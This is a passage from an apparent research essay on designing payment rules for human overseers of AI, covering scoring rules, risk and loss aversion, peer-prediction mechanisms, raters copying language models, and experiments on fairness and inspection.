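A risk-averse reviewer does better by reporting something closer to 50%. If she believes 80% and reports it, she earns 96 cents when the answer is right and 36 cents when it is wrong. If she reports 74%, she earns 93 cents or 45 cents. The second pair is worth slightly less on average but varies less. With square-root utility, her best report satisfies:

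*p* · (1 − *r*)/√(1 − (1 − *r*)²) = (1 − *p*) · *r*/√(1 − *r*²)

For a belief of 0.80, the solution is to report about 0.74, and for a belief of 0.99, it is to report 0.96. A protocol that sends an answer to a second reviewer whenever the first reports less than 75% confidence would therefore send on answers that the first reviewer is 80% sure about.

Concave utility doesn't explain everything people do under this rule. *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2015) describes an earlier test in which 93 people reported known probabilities between 5% and 100%. They reported exactly 50% in 15.3% of cases, but 50% was the correct answer in only 5%. Offerman and Palley explain this with *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In their model, people compare what they get with what they expected, and reporting 50% prevents disappointment because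 it guarantees the same payment whatever happens. If losses count 2.4 times as much as gains and people otherwise treat money and probabilities linearly, everyone with a belief between about 29% and 71% reports exactly 50%.

### Correcting the reports

Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed a way to undo these distortions in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009). The principal first asks each person to report probabilities for a range of events whose true probabilities they both know, such as die rolls, and pays for the reports with the quadratic rule. This gives a curve relating her reports to the true probabilities, which the principal uses to correct her later reports. If she reports 74% when the true probability is 80%, the principal treats a later report of 74% about an AI's answer as 80%. The correction works whatever her reason for shading her reports, as long as she shades them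 the same way for dice and for AI answers.

Sonnemans and Offerman had tried an early version of this correction on 21 people. After watching a series of coin tosses, participants stated the probability that the coin was a fake that tended to repeat its last outcome. They later made nine choices among gambles that had the scoring rule's payoffs and known odds. If someone chose the gamble meant for a 70% belief when the true odds were 80%, the researchers treated that person's 70% reports as beliefs of 80%. The correction moved the average report only from 60.8% to 60.3%, and the average individual difference was 3.6 percentage points. The sample was small, and the researchers dropped three people whose choices were inconsistent.

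The correction requires many questions to draw each person's curve, as Offerman and Palley note. It also can't recover a person's belief from a report of 50% if they give that report for every belief between 29% and 71%. Offerman and Palley instead shrink the scoring rule's losses in advance. If losses feel 2.4 times as bad as equal gains, dividing them by 2.4 restores the incentive to tell the truth. In their experiment, one adjustment based on typical loss aversion brought reports very close to the true probabilities, and fitting the adjustment to each person didn't improve the results.

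Sonnemans and Offerman also tested whether paying for accuracy improves probability estimates. People estimated how much of a wheel of fortune was blue and could ask for up to 20 time-consuming spins before answering. Those paid by the quadratic rule did not differ detectably in effort or accuracy from those paid a flat fee. This resembles the null results for bonuses in the emissions study, and may mean that a principal can sometimes get honest probabilities just by asking.

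### Paying in chances of winning a prize

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) proposes a way to remove the problem of risk aversion. Its rule offers everyone the same prize and uses the report to set the chance of winning it. The principal calculates the squared error of the report *r*, which is (1 − *r*)² if the answer is right and *r*² if it is wrong, and then draws a random number between 0 and 1. The reviewer wins if the error is smaller than that number. With an $8 prize, a report of 80% gives her a 96% chance of winning if the answer is right and a 36% chance if it is wrong.

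These are the quadratic rule's numbers with chances in place of cents, so the earlier proof shows that a truthful report maximises her overall chance of winning. Her attitude to risk no longer matters because the only possible outcomes are $8 and nothing. She prefers a higher chance of getting all $8, however little she values the eighth dollar compared with the first. Sandroni and Shmaya show that the same conversion works for other proper scoring rules.

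In Hossain and Okui's experiments, reports were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule than under the quadratic one. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result with a different group of people using each rule. However, Sonnemans and Offerman cite a 1999 study suggesting that paying people in lottery tickets does not make them behave as if they were risk-neutral.

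### What happened when people saw the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on a question with an obvious answer. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the probability that the computer would select the red one, for example a 2-in-10 chance. They then reported how likely it was that the selected urn was red. The prize was $8, and each student did this in ten rounds. (After each first report, they also saw balls drawn from the urn and updated their estimates.)

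Four groups of about 60 people each were told that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning. The first group also had a full explanation and could see on the screen how each report would change their chance of winning in either case. The second had the same information plus a calculator that combined the two chances into an overall one. The third heard only a short description of the procedure without numbers, and the fourth had no details. In the table, a false report is any report that differs from the stated probability, and the last column gives the share of all reports on uneven probabilities that moved toward 50%.

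| | False reports, all | False reports, stated probability 50% | False reports, other probabilities | Shifted toward 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Full details and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description without numbers | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Seeing the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. False reports in the first group were off by an average of 16.7 percentage points, so most weren't accidental movements of the slider. Another group started without details of the incentives but saw after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

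Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause of the misreporting. Danz and colleagues measured each participant's attitude to risk, and it predicted neither how often they misreported nor whether they moved toward 50%. A better explanation is that a false report costs little and can look like a good trade. Someone who knows the probability of the red urn is 80% but reports 70% lowers her overall chance of winning the prize from 84% to 83%, a loss worth 8 cents. On the screen, she sees her chance fall by 5 points if the urn is red and rise by 15 if it is blue, which looks attractive unless she remembers that red is four times as likely. Some participants also liked the certainty of reporting 50%, which gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it is.

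Comparing the groups gives a rough breakdown of the false reports for probabilities other than 50%. About 38% would have occurred without any information about the incentives. About 25% came from people failing to combine the two chances, a step the calculator does for them. The remaining 37% came from something else about the incentives, perhaps a wish to hedge.

### Testing a payment rule on people

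Danz and colleagues conclude that a payment rule should be behaviourally incentive-compatible, so that it works as intended on people who know the incentives. They propose two minimum tests. First, telling people about the incentives should make them more truthful. Second, most people who choose directly among the payoffs should pick the option that is, in theory, best for them.

The binarized rule failed the second test too. The researchers asked 162 people to choose among the pairs of winning chances that the rule offers. They told people how likely each half of the pair was to count, and didn't ask them to report a probability. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the red half had a 20% chance of counting, 50.6% chose a pair that was too close to even, and 19.8% chose one that was too close to the nearer extreme.

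These tests also work for other oversight payments. For the $3 bonus in the first example, the principal could explain the rule to half the reviewers and see whether they catch more errors than the others.

Overseers of AI nearly always have to work out an answer rather than repeat a stated probability. When participants had to do this, by estimating a probability after seeing balls drawn from the urn, knowing the incentives did not appear to help. With full details of the incentives, 33% of estimates were more than 15 points from the correct one, compared with 25–28% in most of the other conditions. On questions where the correct answer was neither near 50% nor at an extreme, 11.6% of estimates with full details were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% with no details. The effect is smaller than for stated probabilities but in the same direction.

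The results also don't contradict Hossain and Okui, who compared the binarized rule with the quadratic one, because a rule can improve on its predecessor and still discourage honesty. Danz and colleagues found that explaining the quadratic rule also raised false reports, from 25.6% to 39.2%. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) reports the same pattern for a third method, which also compares the report with a random number. People who knew the incentives but misunderstood them spent just as long on the task. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews such tests and concludes that the most popular methods all fail them.

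A principal could respond by telling overseers only that honest reports pay best. This is true, and in the experiment it worked better than a full explanation. It might not work for long with overseers who do the job every day, because the group that learned from feedback reached the fully informed group's error rate within four rounds. Overseers may also object to a pay rule that nobody will explain to them.

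Asking a cruder question, as Danz and colleagues suggest, seems more promising. Suppose the principal asks only whether an answer is more likely right than wrong and pays $8 for a correct verdict. A reviewer who is 80% sure wins 80% of the time if she reports honestly and 20% of the time if she doesn't, so a false report lowers her chance of winning by 60 percentage points instead of one. The principal learns less, because a reviewer who is 51% sure gives the same verdict as one who is 99% sure, but many protocols only require knowing whether a probability is above some cut-off. To find out whether the reviewer thinks an answer has more than a 30% chance of being wrong, the principal could let her choose between $8 if the answer is wrong and a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of $8.

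### Weighting verdicts by confidence

Distorted confidence does more damage when a principal uses it to combine verdicts, as the AISI agenda proposes. Suppose three raters judge an answer independently, and the answer is equally likely beforehand to be right or wrong. The best weight for each verdict is then the logarithm of the rater's odds, ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the probability that the rater is correct. If one rater is 90% sure that the answer is wrong, that verdict has a weight of 2.20. If the other two are each 70% sure that it is right, their verdicts have a weight of 0.85 each, or 1.69 together, so the more confident rater correctly outweighs them.

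If all three have square-root utility and earn money under the quadratic rule, the confident rater reports 83% and the other two report 65%. The weights fall to 1.62 against 1.27, so the verdict stays the same, though the pooled estimate is less certain than it should be. But if only the confident rater is risk-averse, the weights are 1.62 against 1.69, and the answer passes. The verdict changes because the raters distort their confidence by different amounts. If the other two are loss-averse and report exactly 50%, they get no weight.

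Danz and colleagues show that such differences can occur between groups. They repeated a well-known study of gender and competition with 142 students, who estimated their chances of coming first in a group of four. When students were not given details of the incentives, men put their chances about 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. With details, the gap was 4 points and could easily have been chance. Men's estimates without details were further from the centre, so they had more room to move toward it. A principal that weighted these students by confidence would weight men relative to women quite differently depending on how much it had explained about their pay.

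If the principal eventually learns which answers were right, it can correct the weights without using dice. For example, if 80% of the answers a rater scored at 74% turn out to be right, the principal can treat her 74% as 80%. This requires many checked answers per rater, and for rare errors possibly more than the principal has.

### When a cautious reviewer flags an answer

Risk aversion also affects yes-or-no decisions if the two mistakes cost the reviewer different amounts. Suppose she has to flag an answer or let it pass, and she thinks it is wrong with probability *p*. She loses *M* dollars for a miss and *F* for a false alarm. If she is risk-neutral, she flags the answer when *p* is at least *F*/(*F* + *M*). A risk-averse reviewer uses the same formula with lost utility in place of lost dollars.

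For example, a reviewer might have a $100 bonus and lose all of it for a miss (passing a wrong answer) but only $36 for a false alarm (flagging a correct one). If she is risk-neutral, she flags any answer that she thinks has at least a 26% chance of being wrong. If she is risk-averse, with square-root utility, she loses 10 units of utility for a miss and 2 for a false alarm, so she flags at 17%. If the penalties are reversed, the thresholds are 74% and 83%, and the risk-averse reviewer passes an answer that she is 80% sure is wrong. Her caution protects her bonus, but it makes the system safer only if she loses more for a miss than for a false alarm.

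Loss aversion can affect a reviewer's decisions when she faces both rewards and fines. If she earns $1 for a correct flag, pays $1 for a false one and gets nothing for passing, she will flag once she is 50% sure the flag is correct, provided she is risk-neutral. If she feels losses 2.4 times as strongly as gains, she will wait until she is 71% sure. Paying her $1 for any correct decision, whether a flag or a pass, brings the threshold back to 50%.

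A principal that worries more about misses than false alarms might pay $4 for a correct flag and $1 for a correct pass, expecting reviewers to flag when they think a problem is at least 20% likely. But a reviewer with square-root utility values $4 only twice as much as $1, so her threshold is 33%. To lower it to 20%, the principal would have to pay $16 for a correct flag. Unequal rewards therefore shift a risk-averse reviewer's threshold less than the principal expects, while unequal penalties shift it more.

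## Paying overseers for agreeing with one another

The payment rules described so far work only if the principal eventually learns the right answer to some of the items, and often it never does. When raters say which of two replies they prefer, or whether a comment is offensive, there may be no right answer beyond what careful people think. In other cases the answer comes too late to affect pay, or the overseer's decision makes it impossible to learn. If she blocks an AI agent's action, for example, nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm.

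In *peer prediction*, the principal pays each overseer according to how her report relates to other people's reports. This can make honest work an equilibrium, but it also allows equilibria in which nobody does any work, and participants in experiments have reached them. If all the overseers can consult the same language model, they can reach one of these equilibria particularly easily by each reporting the model's answer.

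### Output agreement

The simplest rule, *output agreement*, pays two raters whenever they give the same answer. Suppose they check independently and are each right 90% of the time on a yes/no question. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

If yes and no are equally common, a rater who guesses agrees with a careful colleague half the time. Checking therefore raises her chance of being paid by 32 percentage points, as long as the colleague checks too. If the colleague always says yes, she does best to do the same. Both then earn the payment every time without reading anything, as they would if both always said no.

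Honest reporting may not be an equilibrium when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers look for errors in an AI's answers, the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and each reviewer judges 90% of items correctly. A reviewer who thinks she has found an error has a 32% chance of being right, and there is a 36% chance that an honest colleague will flag the same item. She is therefore more likely to match her colleague if she doesn't flag it. Yet two independent flags would mean an 81% chance of an error, so paying for agreement discourages reviewers from reporting information that the principal badly needs.

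*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so she won't report what happened if she is rewarded for agreeing with others. Rewarding agreement also penalises skill. Most workers in Beck and colleagues' emissions study missed the errors of definition, so anyone who reported one would usually have lost an agreement bonus.

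### Peer prediction with a scoring rule

Miller and colleagues' remedy is to treat each rater's report as evidence about what a second rater will say. The principal converts the report into a forecast of the second rater's report, then pays the first rater according to the forecast's score under a proper scoring rule.

Their example concerns product reviews, but the numbers work equally well for AI answers. Half the answers are good and half are poor. A rater likes a good answer 85% of the time and a poor one 45% of the time. The chance that a second rater will like an answer is 71% if the first rater likes it and 54% if she dislikes it. Under output agreement, the first rater would always say she liked the answer, because the second rater will probably like it in either case.

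Under the new rule, the principal turns "like" into a 71% forecast that the second rater will like the answer and "dislike" into a 54% forecast. The rater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that her forecast gave to what the second rater actually reported. If she dislikes the answer, her expected scores are:

Report "dislike": 0.54 · ln 0.54 + 0.46 · ln 0.46 = −0.69

Report "like": 0.54 · ln 0.71 + 0.46 · ln 0.29 = −0.75

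A rater scores better by being honest, provided that the second rater is honest too. The principal can add a constant to the scores so that nobody owes money. The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the principal to calculate the scores correctly. To do that, the principal has to know how often raters like good and poor answers, and how common each kind is.

Raters can still score higher by not reading what they rate. If everyone always reports "like", each report scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. No one gains by switching to "dislike", which would score only −0.62. Always reporting "dislike" is also an equilibrium, but its score of −0.77 is lower than the honest average.

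### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, which works without the principal knowing these probabilities. Each rater gives her own answer and also estimates what share of the other raters will give each answer. Her own answer then earns:

ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

This scoring rule rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. An answer's score is the natural log of the share of raters who gave it divided by the average predicted share, where the average is a geometric mean. If 30% of raters call a reply harmful and the average prediction was 20%, "harmful" scores ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the other 70% call it harmless and the average prediction was 80%, "harmless" scores −0.13. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

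Raters can expect to earn more by answering honestly because people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do. In the previous example, raters who dislike an answer expect 46% of the others to dislike it, while those who like it expect only 29% to. A rater who dislikes it therefore expects the actual share of dislikes to be 46% and the average prediction to be somewhere between 29% and 46%. Since she expects "dislike" to be more common than predicted, and "like" to be rarer, she does best to report "dislike".

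Under Prelec's rule, if everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so the answer scores zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, describe honesty as the rule's best-paid equilibrium. But that result requires the number of raters per item to grow without limit, which few principals could afford. A later version works with small groups, but raters earn the highest possible reward when they all give the same answer.

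### Subtracting agreement across unrelated tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own rule needs only two raters per item, if each of them also rates other items. It pays for agreement on the same item and subtracts the agreement one would expect from how often each rater says yes in general. For a given item, the score is:

*A* − [*y*₁ · *y*₂ + (1 − *y*₁) · (1 − *y*₂)]

*A* is 1 if the two raters agree and 0 if they don't. *y*₁ and *y*₂ are each rater's share of yes answers on other items, with no item appearing in both sets. The principal multiplies the score by a fixed amount of money.

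Two careful raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items. If the answers are balanced, the expected agreement is 50%, so they score 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 on average. Two raters who always say yes agree on everything, but their expected agreement is 100% too, so they score zero. Someone who tosses a coin also scores zero on average.

In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, honest effort by everyone is an equilibrium and pays at least as much as any other. Giving constant answers is also an equilibrium, but an unattractive one. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) likewise proves for a related rule that all uninformative reports are equilibria and earn zero. If everyone checked and then reported the opposite, they would earn the same as honest raters, but it is hard to see why they would do this. Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that if each item has any chance of going to a trusted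 rater who rates it honestly, honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium.

The rule has trouble with rare errors. If a rater is right with probability *p* and the true answer is yes for a share *h* of items, two honest raters score an average of:

2 · (2*p* − 1)² · *h* · (1 − *h*)

With *p* at 90%, the gain from checking falls from 0.32 points for balanced answers to 0.061 when 5% of items are errors and 0.013 when 1% are. If checking costs a rater 20 cents, the pay per point must be at least 62.5 cents, $3.29 and $15.78 respectively. As with accuracy pay, the rate has to rise without limit as errors become rarer.

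### What people did when paid to agree

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested peer prediction in 861 games with 1,988 people on Mechanical Turk. Players imagined they were children collecting sweets on Halloween. In each round, the computer picked one of two types of house with equal probability. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets in one type and 70% in the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid players according to how their claims compared. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims.

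The researchers tried four peer-prediction rules. The first two used groups of three and paid players for matching another player's claim. The first paid more for matching on M&M's, while the second paid the same for either sweet, which is plain output agreement. The other two used groups of four and more complicated payments meant to make identical claims unattractive. The first three rules ran for 20 rounds each, and the fourth ran for 30. The table shows how the games ended, as estimated by a statistical model of the players' strategies.

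| | Pay if all claims match | Average pay if all are honest | Games in which players coordinated without information | Games in which all players were honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, M&M's pay more | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | about 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| Matching, equal pay | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Identical claims not an equilibrium | $0.80 | $0.90 | under 5% | none |
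| Identical claims pay little | $0.15 | $0.50 | under 2% | none |

Players learned to coordinate as they played. Under the first rule, a third of them claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to doing so during the game. Under the second rule, many settled on gummy bears, and some said afterwards that they had noticed gummy bears were slightly more common. Another group played alone for a fixed $0.90 per round, and two thirds of them told the truth in every round, although they had no financial reason to.

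*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) suggests that the rules may have failed partly because they had more than one equilibrium. It proposes designing payments that make truth-telling the obvious equilibrium to choose. But the fourth rule already paid more than three times as much for honesty as for identical claims, and no game settled on honesty. Players may have found the payment table too hard to reason about. Under the third rule, more than half of them used a strategy close to random.

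*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of these methods, concludes from Gao and colleagues' results that peer prediction made reports less truthful than simply asking. The experiment is consistent with this, but the game differs from oversight work. Players saw their sweet without any effort, so the experiment tests whether paying for agreement discourages honesty but can't show whether it makes people check. Gao and colleagues think peer prediction may suit tasks where honest answers take much more effort than strategic ones. The instructions also made clear that false claims were acceptable, and the same people played together for the whole game, whereas raters usually don't know who else is rating an item. Finally, the fixed-pay players, unlike the others, played alone, so the difference in pay may not explain the whole gap.

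### Agreement pay that improved ratings

Paying raters for agreeing with one another has worked better in experiments with real rating tasks. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, compared social and financial incentives for online workers analysing a website's content. Workers were more accurate when they had a financial incentive and had to think about how other workers would answer. Most of the other schemes had weak effects, and results depended heavily on how difficult the question was.

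According to Gao and colleagues, one of these financial schemes came with a description of the Bayesian truth serum. Workers are unlikely to have worked out the logarithms in its formula. Thinking about what other careful people would say may have made them read more carefully, or they may have believed that the principal could detect careless answers. Either would help a principal without being evidence that the formula itself works.

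Gao and colleagues also describe a survey by John and colleagues (2012), which asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices. More admitted to doing so under the truth serum than in a control group. This suggests greater honesty, since people have little reason to confess to things they haven't done, though nobody could verify the answers.

*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested a related bonus, the *peer truth serum*, which pays workers more for agreeing on answers that are otherwise uncommon. It was meant to correct biases that many workers share, which adding more workers doesn't fix. The experiments showed that it could do this and raise accuracy by up to 80%, though the typical gain was presumably smaller.

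Some of the positive results are less convincing than others. In a 2020 experiment on long-term forecasting, peer-prediction incentives reportedly kept people more engaged than pay for accuracy did. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* finds this evidence unpersuasive, partly because it is unclear what participants were told or whether they understood the rules.

### Two raters with the same AI

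Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters can't coordinate because they don't know who their co-raters are. But raters who copy the same language model give matching answers on every item without coordinating. Their answers vary from one item to the next, so they look like people responding to real differences between items. On a balanced set of questions, they agree 100% of the time, against an expected 50%, and score 0.50, while careful raters score 0.32. Their score doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, since they would also score 0.50 if it gave them both the same random answers.

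Whether a single rater gains by copying depends on the AI's accuracy and on what her colleague does. The table gives her average score when the AI is right 80% of the time, people are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Colleague checks | Colleague copies the AI |
|---|---|---|
| She checks | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| She copies the AI | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Both raters checking and both raters copying the AI can each be an equilibrium here, but copying pays more and takes no effort. When her colleague checks, a rater earns 0.08 points more by checking than by copying, so checking is worthwhile only if those points are worth more than the effort. If a check costs her 20 cents, she must be paid at least $2.50 per point instead of 62.5 cents. If the AI is as accurate as she is, copying also earns her 0.32 points when her colleague checks, so honest checking is not an equilibrium at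 any rate of pay.

A few trusted raters can't restore honesty either. Suppose everyone else copies an AI that is right 80% of the time, and the principal sometimes pairs a rater with a trusted colleague who always checks. Even if checking took no effort, it would earn the rater more than copying only if more than about 76% of pairings were with the trusted colleague. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, any small chance of such a pairing would be enough, because a rater who makes no effort can only guess at random.

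### How many raters use language models

Mercor has caught some of its contractors using AI, but it is uncertain how common this is among paid raters. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, which estimated that up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers given a text-summarising task used language models to cheat.

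The figure may not apply to rating. Writing a summary takes much longer than clicking a label, so a worker saves more time by delegating the summary. But copied labels are harder to detect, because most methods for detecting AI-generated content analyse writing style, which a yes-or-no label doesn't have.

### Paying only for what the AI doesn't know

Zhang and colleagues propose a rule that should pay nothing to raters who copy a language model. The principal first asks the model to answer some of the same questions, then groups those questions by its answer. Within each group, a rater earns credit for agreeing with a colleague on the same question and loses credit when their answers to different questions agree. A rater who copied the model says yes to every question in the group that the model answered with yes. She therefore agrees with a colleague no more often on the same question than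 on different ones, and she scores zero.

In the worked example, with an AI that is right 80% of the time, two careful raters still agree on 82% of items. But the expected agreement within each group is now 61.5%, because most items in a group have the same true answer. Careful raters therefore score 0.205, and anyone who copies the principal's AI exactly scores zero. The careful raters' score falls to 0.115 if the AI is right 90% of the time, and to 0.013 at 99%. As the AI improves, people know less that it doesn't, so a principal who wants them to keep checking has to pay more for each point.

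Real language models don't give the same answer every time, so Zhang and colleagues tested how well the principal's copy accounts for the raters' copies. They used human labels from two sources. One had 3,459 social media comments, each judged by five workers for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The other had 10,461 comparisons of two AI answers, each rated by two ordinary labellers and two experts. They then generated labels with GPT-4 and four other language models.

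On the comparisons, GPT-4's labels were initially more closely related to a human's labels than two experts' labels were to each other. A rule based on agreement alone would have favoured GPT-4 over an expert. Once the researchers took a second set of GPT-4 labels into account, the two experts' labels were more closely related. This adjustment worked consistently only when the principal used the same model as the copiers. With a different model, much of the connection between copied and human labels often remained, so a principal would have to guess which model its raters use.

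To test whether the method could identify copiers, the researchers replaced some labellers with simulated cheaters that copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen human labeller scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, averaged over different mixes of cheaters, where 0.50 is no better than chance.

| | Output agreement | Agreement minus agreement across questions | The same, within groups by AI answer |
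|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred AI answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Subtracting agreement across questions produced most of the gain on the social media comments. Sorting by the AI's answer made a large difference only for preferences between AI answers, the kind of rating developers use in training. Even with these preferences, some human labellers scored below the average cheater. They may have had harder questions, or they may have been cheating too, since the researchers could not tell who had worked honestly.

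The labels came from people, but the copying was simulated, so the study doesn't show what raters would do if their pay depended on this score. They might switch to a model the principal hasn't tried. They might also do some of the work and blend their own judgment with the AI's answer. Zhang and colleagues think detecting this kind of strategy may require substantial checking against the truth, which peer prediction was supposed to avoid. The models they tested are also old now. If newer ones predict human preferences better, the method will have less to detect.

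*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of human raters, using it to evaluate and train them. One model, acting as an expert, sees a second model's answer to a question and predicts how a third will answer it. The second model's score depends on how its answer changes the probability that the expert gives to the third model's actual answer. Success with this method wouldn't show that people respond as intended to being paid for agreement. Models trained on similar data can also make the same mistakes, and this scoring could reward them for it.

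## Fairness, cooperation and fear of blame

Concern for money and effort alone can't explain why most of the fixed-pay players in the Halloween experiment always told the truth. At least three other motives matter for oversight. People will give up money to make an AI fairer, which changes the feedback it learns from. Inspectors who can reward good conduct tend to build cooperative relationships and check less. Overseers who fear blame avoid mistakes that other people will see, which can make them stricter or more lenient.

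### Turning down money to teach an AI fairness

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people reject offers they consider unfair, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used this game to test whether people behave differently when an AI will learn from them. Participants responded to offers from other people or from an AI, and the researchers told some of them that their responses would train an AI to play the game. WashU, the researchers' university, describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each and payouts of $1 to $6. Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often,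 even though this cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them that their decisions were no longer training an AI.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, an earlier paper by the same team, found that people also gave up money to train an AI they would never encounter. This counts against the selfish explanation that people gave up money to get better offers for themselves later.

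This could affect what an AI learns. Suppose an AI is trained to keep as much as possible when splitting $10, and can offer either $2 or $5. Everyone accepts $5, so that offer always earns the AI $5. If 65% of people accept $2 in ordinary play, that offer earns an average of $5.20, and the AI learns to make the unfair offer. If only 50% accept $2 when they know they are training the AI, the unfair offer earns an average of $4, and the AI learns to offer $5. The people who trained it got the AI they wanted, but a developer who treats their responses as a record of ordinary behaviour will overestimate how many people ordinarily reject $2.

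Whether this counts as a distortion depends on what the feedback is for. If a developer wants to know how people think an AI should behave, the answers people give while thinking about that question may be better than their everyday choices. But those answers are biased if the developer wants to predict what users will accept. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Ho links the finding to a wider mismatch between training and deployment, giving the example of facial recognition that works less well for people of colour, partly because the training data are unrepresentative. Recruiting a more representative group would help with facial recognition but not here, because the same person gives different answers when she knows an AI is learning from her.

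The motive could also lead raters to exaggerate. Suppose ten raters score an answer from 0 to 10 and the developer trains on the average. Nine of them give it an 8, and the tenth thinks it deserves a 6. An honest score lowers the average from 8 to 7.8, but a score of 0 lowers it to 7.2. The ultimatum game can't show whether people would do this, because responders can only accept or reject an offer.

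It is also unclear how strongly fairness affects ordinary rating work. The participants rejected offers that were unfair to themselves, but a rater comparing two summaries of an article has no such grievance. Raters might care more when an answer insults a group they belong to or gives advice they think is harmful. It is not clear either how much thought goes into the change. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, ran three further experiments on whether people follow a social norm intuitively or deliberately pursue their own gain. This matters for raters who work under time pressure, since a deliberate strategy takes longer than an intuitive reaction.

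### Inspectors who can reward and punish

*Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) let the inspector decide on fines and bonuses, which the rules had fixed in advance in the earlier experiment. The 178 participants formed 89 pairs of an "employer" and an "employee", who played together for at least 70 rounds. In each round, the employee chose whether to work, which cost her 15 points and earned the employer 40. At the same time, the employer chose whether to pay 15 points for an inspection. An employee caught shirking lost her wage of 20 points. In the one-round equilibrium, employees shirk 75% of the time and employers inspect 75% of the time.

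One group played only this game. In four other groups, the employer could then spend up to 5 points either rewarding or sanctioning the employee, depending on the group. Each point added 3 to the employee's earnings or took 3 away. In two of these groups, the employer could do this only after an inspection, and in the other two, at any time. A selfish employer would never spend these points in a single round, so the one-round theory predicts that these powers will change nothing.

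The table's last column is an estimate based on the game's payoffs and the average choices. A pair earns 65 points if the employee works and the employer doesn't inspect. An inspection lowers this total by 15, and shirking lowers it by 25. Each point the employer spends on rewards adds 2 to the total, and each point spent on sanctions removes 4.

| | Inspection | Shirking | Joint earnings per round |
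|---|---|---|---|
| No extra powers | 70% | 46% | about 43 |
| Sanctions after inspection only | 56% | 29% | about 48 |
| Rewards after inspection only | 76% | 29% | about 49 |
| Sanctions at any time | 55% | 29% | about 47 |
| Rewards at any time | 32% | 15% | about 62 |

Nosenzo and colleagues found that rewards and sanctions reduced shirking equally when employers had to inspect before using them, but rewards worked much better when inspection wasn't required. Only the employer gained from sanctions, while employer and employee shared the gains from rewards. In other groups, where employers could use both, they relied mainly on rewards.

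Sanctions seem to have worked mostly as a threat. In the group where employers could punish only after an inspection, employees caught shirking shirked again in the next round 48% of the time after the maximum sanction and 50% of the time after no sanction. Rewards were more clearly linked to later behavior. In the group where employers could reward only after an inspection, employees found working shirked in 27% of the following rounds if they got no reward, against 7% to 18% if they got one. Employers chose whom to reward, so part of this difference may reflect differences between employer-employee pairs rather than the effect of the reward.

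Repetition makes the generosity less puzzling. An employer who never inspects and always gives the maximum reward earns 40 points a round as long as the employee works. If he withholds the reward, he earns 45 once, but play may then revert to the one-round equilibrium, where he earns 15. Continuing to reward is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one in six. In the experiment, that chance was at least four in five until the last round, which the players couldn't identify. The size of the reward also matters. When each point an employer spent changed the employee's earnings by only 1 point, and employers had to inspect first, neither rewards nor sanctions made a significant difference.

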